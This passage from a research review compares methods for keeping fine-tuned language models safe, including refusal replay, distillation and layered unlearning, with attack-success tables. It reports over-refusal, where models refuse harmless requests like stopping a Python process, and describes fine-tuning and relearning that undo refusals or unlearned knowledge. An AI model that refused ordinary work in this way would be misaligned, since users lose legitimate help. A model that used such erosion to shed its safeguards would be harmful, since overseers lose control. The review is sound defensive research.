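| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding at most a few hundred random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's attack success rate. Using only refusals undid most of that increase, and selecting examples by their DataRx scores helped further. With Aegis, even random examples helped every model, so the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of examples within it. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that adding more BeaverTails examples made models less safe, and that adding more Aegis examples sometimes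 did too.

The advantage of difficult requests seems to shrink with more replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed only requests that the original model refused, yet supervised replay reduced Mistral's attack success rate to 1.0%. They replayed about ten times as many examples relative to the task data, and trained on them three times for each task.

### The cost in over-refusal

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) traces over-refusal to the wording of the training examples. A model trained on many harmful requests followed by refusals learns to refuse in response to cues in those requests. Some of the cues are harmless, so the model also refuses ordinary requests that contain them. XSTest includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model that has learned to associate "kill" with refusing may decline to answer it.

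Because of gradient overlap, replaying refusals of some harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse requests the operator never replayed. That explains how 350 refusals can protect against so many other harmful requests, but the same effect makes the model more likely to refuse harmless ones.

Replaying more harmless requests with helpful answers can reduce over-refusal. In two of the task orders on Mistral, with both kinds of replay switched on, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replaced the usual 350 harmful and 150 harmless requests with equal numbers of each. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other, but the attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. Adding distillation to supervised replay also reduced over-refusal, particularly on Llama, where the rate on XSTest fell from 24.9%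 to 10.5%.

Using fewer refusals also helps limit over-refusal. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose as they added safety examples. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it was generally higher in the models that gave fewer harmful answers. Fang and colleagues did not measure it, but their method may be especially prone to it. One of the requests they wanted Llama to refuse was for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would consider that legitimate, and repeated training to refuse it could make the model less useful to novelists.

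Methods other than replay can increase over-refusal too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested SafeLoRA, which alters the weight changes from fine-tuning so that they interfere less with safety. It reduced Llama's attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, the same setting did not reduce harmful answers.

### From refusals to lost knowledge

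All these experiments measure whether a model declines to answer, not whether it still has the knowledge. They show that rehearsal can keep answers suppressed, but not that it can keep unlearned facts from returning.

Facts may also be harder to cover with replayed refusals. Harmful requests share recognisable features, so a few hundred refusals can teach a general rule. But only their names distinguish the ten invented authors that a model should forget from the 190 it should remember. Replaying "I don't know" for nine of the ten might do little to keep the tenth forgotten, and might make the model claim ignorance of the 190. The operator would probably have to replay an example for every fact, which means keeping a list of everything the model was supposed to forget.

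The models had between two and nine billion weights, far fewer than the largest current ones, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested no more than three updates in a row. Automated judges scored the answers. The harmful requests were mostly fixed in advance, so the results provide little evidence of how often the models would comply if someone kept rewording a request.

None of the studies compared mixing refusals throughout the training with putting the same refusals in one block at the end, so they do not show whether spacing matters for models as it does for people.

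### Who runs the later training?

Replay is easiest when developers update their own models, because they have the original safety data, control the training and can measure both harmful answers and over-refusal after every update. If the earlier version already behaves well, they can distill from it with little risk of new over-refusal. Otherwise, they need corrected answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the original model as the distillation target for all three tasks. Using the most recent version instead could preserve any damage from previous updates.

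Hosted fine-tuning, where customers upload data and the provider trains and runs the customised model, is more difficult. The provider can add replay without the customer's help, but the customer's data may contain harmful examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with Llama 2 7B. The provider stored refusals and other safety examples with the safe model's logits, then replayed them through distillation. The amount of safety data was equal to 5% of the customer's data.

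After ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, the attack success rate was 66.0%. With distillation it was 0.5%, although the model's mathematics score fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. When 10% of the customer's data was harmful, the rate was 76.7% without replay and 2.3% with it. With 30% harmful data, replay kept the rate at 4.8%. Distillation probably worked better here than on Mistral because the provider had first trained the model thoroughly to refuse.

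Replay also made the model refuse more harmless requests. With 10% harmful data, the replayed model refused 14.4% of them, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Another method stored no safety examples and instead matched the safe model's internal activations on the customer's own data. The resulting model refused 3.0% of harmless requests and had an attack success rate of 2.7%, but that rate rose to 55.6% when a fifth of the data was harmful.

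Alssum and colleagues also tested a method that uses stored safety examples without training on them. It compares the gradient of the customer's data, $g_u$, with the gradient of the safety examples, $g_s$. If their dot product is negative, the next step would make the refusals less likely, so the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g_u \leftarrow g_u-\frac{g_u\cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s$$

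The correction kept the attack success rate at 0.9% when the fine-tuning data was harmless mathematics, but the rate rose to 16.6% when 10% of the data was harmful. The correction stops a training step from weakening the stored refusals, at least to a first approximation, but it does not strengthen refusals that have already weakened.

Once a developer releases the weights for download, replay depends on whoever trains the model next, and even well-meaning users may weaken its refusals without realising it. Zhang and colleagues found that a higher learning rate generally gave better results on the new task but weakened refusals much more, so a user who looks only at task scores would tend to choose the riskier setting. Two methods could help, but only if the user chooses to apply them. The user could generate safety examples with the method of Fang and colleagues, which takes about 13 minutes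 on a single high-end processor. They could also repair the refusals afterwards, as Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* by copying the original model's refusal direction into the weights of the fine-tuned one.

A developer who cannot count on replay can try to make refusals more durable before release. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* compares stock refusals with answers that explain why the request is harmful. The researchers trained models on one kind or the other, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless examples without replay. On Mistral, the share of harmful responses rose from 24% to 87% with stock refusals and from 11% to 70% with explanations. On Llama 3, it rose from 42% to 80% with stock refusals and from 35% to 61% with explanations. Refusals trained with explanations were somewhat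 more durable, but both models still gave harmful responses to most of the requests after either kind of training.

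## Experiments that repeat the unlearning or remove more at the start

Replaying refusals can keep a model refusing, so an operator might similarly run the forget loss again during later training. A direct test would take a language model that has unlearned some facts and train three copies on the same new task. One copy would learn only the new task, one would have the forget loss mixed in throughout, and one would have the unlearning repeated at intervals. Researchers would then check which copies had recovered the facts. No published study seems to have run this test. The nearest evidence comes from a method that unlearns during fine-tuning for a different reason, and from models put through many deletion requests in a row.

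### Unlearning during fine-tuning

Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*, wanted to help a model learn a new task by making it forget knowledge that interferes with the learning. They used Llama 3.2 1B and five question sets on school mathematics, elementary science, the sentiment of sentences, dentistry and psychology. In each run, the model learned one set and unlearned material from one or all of the others.

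The model first answered the questions it was supposed to forget, and its own answers became the forget set. The researchers estimated how much each answer conflicted with the new task and kept those that conflicted most. During fine-tuning, the model then unlearned one answer for every seven new examples it learned. The loss for each group of eight is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{7}\mathcal{L}(x_i)-\beta\,\mathcal{L}(u)$$

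where the $x_i$ are the new examples and $u$ is the answer to unlearn. The minus sign makes this gradient ascent, and $\beta$, which was 0.05 or 0.1, keeps its effect small.

Jiang and colleagues compared this schedule with two others that used the same proportion of unlearning. In one, all the unlearning took place before the fine-tuning, and in the other, it took place at random points. The table shows how each schedule changed accuracy on the new task when the model unlearned material from all four other sets. The changes are relative, so a gain of 7.0% in mathematics means a rise from 19.7% to 21.1%.

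| New task | Accuracy without unlearning | Unlearning first | Random points | Regular intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.7% | −3.5% | −6.5% | +7.0% |
| Science | 43.0% | −73.9% | −10.1% | +5.5% |
| Sentiment | 49.6% | +2.3% | −0.5% | +2.1% |
| Dentistry | 36.9% | +0.8% | −4.9% | +1.5% |
| Psychology | 46.4% | −7.9% | +9.5% | +7.9% |

Doing all the unlearning first sometimes ruined performance on the new task, probably because it damaged general abilities the model needed. Unlearning in small doses at regular intervals did not cause this harm. This is encouraging for rehearsal because it suggests that an operator could mix a forget loss into later training without harming performance on the new task.

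The researchers also tested the forgotten material right after training. In about half of the combinations, accuracy on it fell by nearly 100% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but dentistry and psychology were much harder to forget. Some of the forgetting was superficial. When the model learned mathematics, where the answer is a number, and unlearned a multiple-choice set, it often failed to choose an option on other multiple-choice sets, even though its reasoning still looked coherent. The unlearning had apparently suppressed a way of answering, much as it suppressed the opening of the answers about the invented authors.

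The experiment does not show whether the forgetting would last, because the model had not unlearned anything beforehand and no further training followed. The comparison of schedules covered only the new task, so it is also unclear whether unlearning throughout training makes a model forget more than unlearning first.

### Many deletion requests in a row

A language model may also go through many deletions in a row, as the image classifiers did, though each round usually targets new material. Xu and colleagues tested their method, FIT, on up to 300 consecutive requests. They used 600 invented texts containing personal information, stand-ins for copyrighted work, and harmful content such as rumours.

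For each unlearning request, FIT first compares the passages in the request with everything the model has already unlearned. It skips a passage that closely resembles an earlier one, unless leaving it out would noticeably change the model's loss on the request. This exception is meant for passages like "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob", which look alike but identify different people. FIT then chooses an unlearning algorithm, using gentler ones for requests to which the model is most sensitive. Finally, it updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most to the request.

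Repeatedly unlearning similar texts is the opposite of rehearsing them. Xu and colleagues argue that it pushes the probabilities of the texts' shared words towards zero, until the model can no longer use those words properly.

They scored each model against a reference model that had learned only the retained texts. If $F$ is the model's score on the forget set and $F_R$ is the reference model's, the forgetting score is

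$$\max\left(0,\;1-\left|\frac{F}{F_R}-1\right|\right)$$

A score of 1 means the two models perform equally well on the forgotten texts. The retention score applies the same formula to the retained texts. The table shows both scores after 60 and 300 requests.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: forgetting | Llama 3 8B: retention | Qwen 3 14B: forgetting | Qwen 3 14B: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.62 → 0 | 0.68 → 0 |
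| Preference optimisation with a retain term | 0.66 → 0.59 | 0.68 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.74 → 0.60 |
| O³ (separate adapters) | 0.93 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.63 | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| FIT | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.78 |

Gradient ascent alone destroyed Llama's performance within 60 requests. Even FIT did some harm to the models. After 300 requests, Qwen scored 74.3% on school mathematics, compared with 84.8% for its reference model, although Llama lost less than two points. Without the step that skips repeated passages, Llama's final scores fell to 0.66 for forgetting and 0.63 for retention. Similar requests are not exact repeats, but these results suggest that an operator who keeps unlearning the same texts should expect some damage.

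Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama models on retained texts, unrelated texts or a mixture, and separately rounded their weights to 4 bits. FIT had the highest forgetting score after fine-tuning on the mixture and after rounding, and was competitive in the other two tests. However, recovery and excessive forgetting both lower this score, so it can't be used to tell them apart. If the reference model scores 0.4 on the forgotten texts, models that score 0.5 and 0.3 both get a forgetting score of 0.75. The later training included no unlearning, so these tests measure how well the earlier unlearning lasted without being repeated.

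Other studies have checked whether earlier deletions survive later ones. *ICU-Bench* (2026) followed the first of 100 deletions in models that process both images and text. Accuracy on retained material declined, while accuracy on the material deleted first sometimes fell and then rose again. *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes similar problems in language models and reports that the parts of the network most relevant to the forgotten material changed markedly from one request to the next. Refreshing a deletion by repeating its original weight change might therefore alter the wrong parts of the network.

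Peleg and colleagues had better results with a shorter series. Their models unlearned four topics one after another with JensUn++, and knowledge of the earlier topics did not return.

*An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025) studied classifiers that alternately learned and unlearned tasks. Deleted tasks partly returned when the network learned similar ones, even after the researchers had removed the deleted tasks' data from the replay set. Later unlearning therefore does not necessarily reinforce earlier unlearning, and an operator would probably have to include the earlier material again.

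### Keeping the material to be forgotten

Refreshers require keeping the forget set, so they are poorly suited to requests to delete personal records. FIT has a similar problem because it compares each request with a history of earlier ones.

Lin and colleagues store weight changes in place of the deleted pictures, but this is also risky, because anyone who obtained the changes could add them back to the model and restore much of what it had lost.

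Some methods get the text for unlearning from the model itself. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) has the model generate what it has learned about a subject, then uses the gradients of that text to find the weights to change. This could work for the first round of unlearning. It seems less suitable for repeating the unlearning later, because a model that still stores a fact but no longer outputs it will not generate the text the method needs.

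*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) also uses text that the model generates, but tries to remove everything outside the retain set. It trains the model to give every possible next word the same probability on this generated text, while ordinary training preserves the chosen skills. An operator could repeat this without storing any forbidden material. But the model would lose everything the operator did not think to include in the retain set, so the method suits a model with a narrow job better than a general assistant.

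Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, studied how much an operator has to store to guarantee that deleted data has no lasting influence. Their guarantee compares the unlearned model $\Theta'$ with the retrained reference model $\Theta_R$:

$$\Pr(\Theta'\in O)\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(\Theta_R\in O)+\delta$$

The same must hold with the two models swapped, for every set $O$ of possible models. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, no test can reliably tell the two models apart. Such a guarantee would make refreshers unnecessary, because two nearly indistinguishable models stay nearly indistinguishable after the same later training, provided that training leaves out the deleted data.

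The least demanding method stores almost nothing. It relies on later training to weaken what the model learned from the deleted task, then adds enough random noise to the published model to hide what remains. The noise reduces performance on retained tasks, especially when the deleted task was recent. Another method performs better but must store information about how the loss curves around the weights. Combining the two methods reduces that storage.

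Hu and colleagues also identify a conflict between protecting old skills and deleting data. In their setup, a penalty keeps the weights close to their previous values during new learning, which helps the model remember old tasks but can also preserve traces of tasks it should forget. Their guarantee depends on bounds on the loss that would be very hard to verify for a large language model, so it is not yet a practical alternative to refreshers.

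### Unlearning more thoroughly

Instead of repeating the unlearning, an operator could unlearn more thoroughly at the start, much as longer repetition slowed forgetting in people. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested models after 200 or 400 steps of unlearning. A model unlearned for 400 steps with JensUn answered only 3% of the forgotten questions after further training on either unrelated data or the retain set. A model unlearned with the next-best method, representation misdirection, answered 23%.

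The researchers also retrained a JensUn model on the forgotten questions about two of its five topics. After 200 steps, it could answer 5% of the questions about the other three topics, and after 1,000 steps, 15%. Peleg and colleagues saw more recovery with the same method, perhaps because they asked about each fact in many more ways.

Extra steps may not help if they only strengthen the suppression. In *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the researchers examined which neurons push a model towards a forgotten answer and which push it away. They measured the contribution of a neuron with activation $h$ as

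$$A=h\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h}$$

where $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the forgotten answer. A positive $A$ means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative $A$ means that it opposes it. Common unlearning methods mostly strengthened the opposition and left much of the support in place, which would explain why later training can bring the answer back.

Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty on new opposition, so that unlearning has to reduce the support instead. They tested it on facts about celebrities, using gradient ascent with a retain term. All the models scored 0% on the forgotten facts before further training.

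| Further training | Llama 3.2 3B: without penalty | Llama 3.2 3B: with penalty | Qwen 2.5 3B: without penalty | Qwen 2.5 3B: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 general instructions | 33.3% | 13.3% | 23.3% | 13.0% |
| One tenth of the forget set | 48.1% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 4.8% |

The penalty clearly improved gradient ascent, but its advantage over other methods was sometimes small. After training on general instructions, a Llama model that had unlearned the facts with representation misdirection scored 14.3%, almost the same as the model with the penalty.

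### Unlearning in layers

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, took a different approach. They tried to give the model several separate forms of suppression, so that later training would be less likely to undo them all. They split the forget set into three groups, A, B and C, and unlearned it in three stages:

| Stage | Unlearn | Keep |
|---|---|---|
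| 1 | A | B, C and the retain set |
| 2 | A and B | C and the retain set |
| 3 | A, B and C | The retain set |

In the first stage, the model has to suppress A without suppressing B or C. If it later relearns B, the suppression specific to A should survive.

Qian and colleagues tested this on a model with seven billion weights, using representation misdirection for the unlearning and four-option questions about hazardous knowledge. They retrained the model on one group of questions and tested it on the others, where guessing would give 25% accuracy.

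| Retrained on | Tested on | Ordinary unlearning | Layered unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% |

Relearning C no longer brought back A, but relearning A brought back C slightly more than before. A version based on preference optimisation gave some protection in both directions. Retraining on ordinary text about the subject instead of questions weakened the protection. With representation misdirection, relearning C raised accuracy on A to 36% with layers and 50% without them.

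Layered unlearning is partly repetition, since the model unlearns group A three times, group B twice and group C once. Group A was also the best protected. But repetition alone probably does not explain the result, because Qian and colleagues report that ordinary unlearning does not reach the same solutions however long it runs.

The method takes more computing time and needs careful tuning at every stage. It also becomes harder with more groups, because the model has to distinguish every pair of them, and the number of pairs rises from three with three groups to 45 with ten. Qian and colleagues did not test later training on harmless data, so it is unclear whether layers would help an operator who never trains on the forget set again.

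### Training a fresh model on an unlearned model's outputs

In the experiments on refusals, distillation kept a model close to its earlier behaviour. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distillation may leave hidden knowledge untouched. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean for another 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference model.

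An operator who uses distillation as a refresher could therefore keep the outputs exactly right and still need refreshers indefinitely.

By contrast, when the researchers trained a model with random starting weights on the same outputs, it later learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. Training a new model on the outputs of an ordinary unlearned model also worked reasonably well. The new model had never known Korean, and the unlearned model's outputs no longer taught the language.

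Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights $\theta$ and then repairs them by distillation from an undamaged copy:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original weights to replace. A larger $\alpha$ gives more protection but makes the repair take longer. The method resembles weight distortion in image classifiers, except that the outputs of the unlearned model guide the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computing power. It also required labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

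The method worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, a released model with about two billion weights. It slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but the model's score on a general knowledge test was 4.88% lower, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as pretraining.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

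A developer who knows what a model should not learn can remove it from the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with text related to biological threats, and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Another version used a small language model to decide which flagged documents to keep in the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

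The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtering remained effective under this training more than ten times as long as existing safeguards added after pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models in the same way on general encyclopedia text. This test is more relevant to ordinary later training because the data is harmless. The filtered models' knowledge of biological threats did not change, while the suppression in models protected by circuit breakers quickly failed. The filtered models had almost nothing to recover, so they needed no unlearning afterward.

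A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Circuit breakers helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by prompts that contained the information. Filtering also doesn't help an operator who receives a deletion request after training, unless they train the model again.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions instead of lowering them, possibly because the documents made the models better at guessing. An operator has reason to be cautious about using invented facts as a refresher.

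### Rehearsal or deeper removal?

No published study seems to have compared rehearsed unlearning with deeper removal under the same later training. Lee and colleagues compared distillation with other unlearning methods, and O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breakers, but both teams applied the suppression only once. Comparing results across the two studies cannot answer the question either, because they used different models, material and later training.

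A fair comparison would train three models on the same new task: one whose unlearning is repeated regularly, one that had more removed at the start, and one that went through unlearning only once. Training should then continue without the repeated unlearning. If the forgotten facts returned at that point, the repetition had only kept them suppressed.

Saving compute would rarely justify deeper removal on its own. Suppose a round of fine-tuning takes 0.1% as much compute as pretraining, and the refresher adds one seventh to that amount, as in the schedule of Jiang and colleagues. Distillation that uses 60% as much compute as pretraining would then use as much as the refreshers in 4,200 rounds of fine-tuning. Deeper removal has a stronger case when the operator cannot keep the forget set, or when other people will train the model and may leave the refreshers out.
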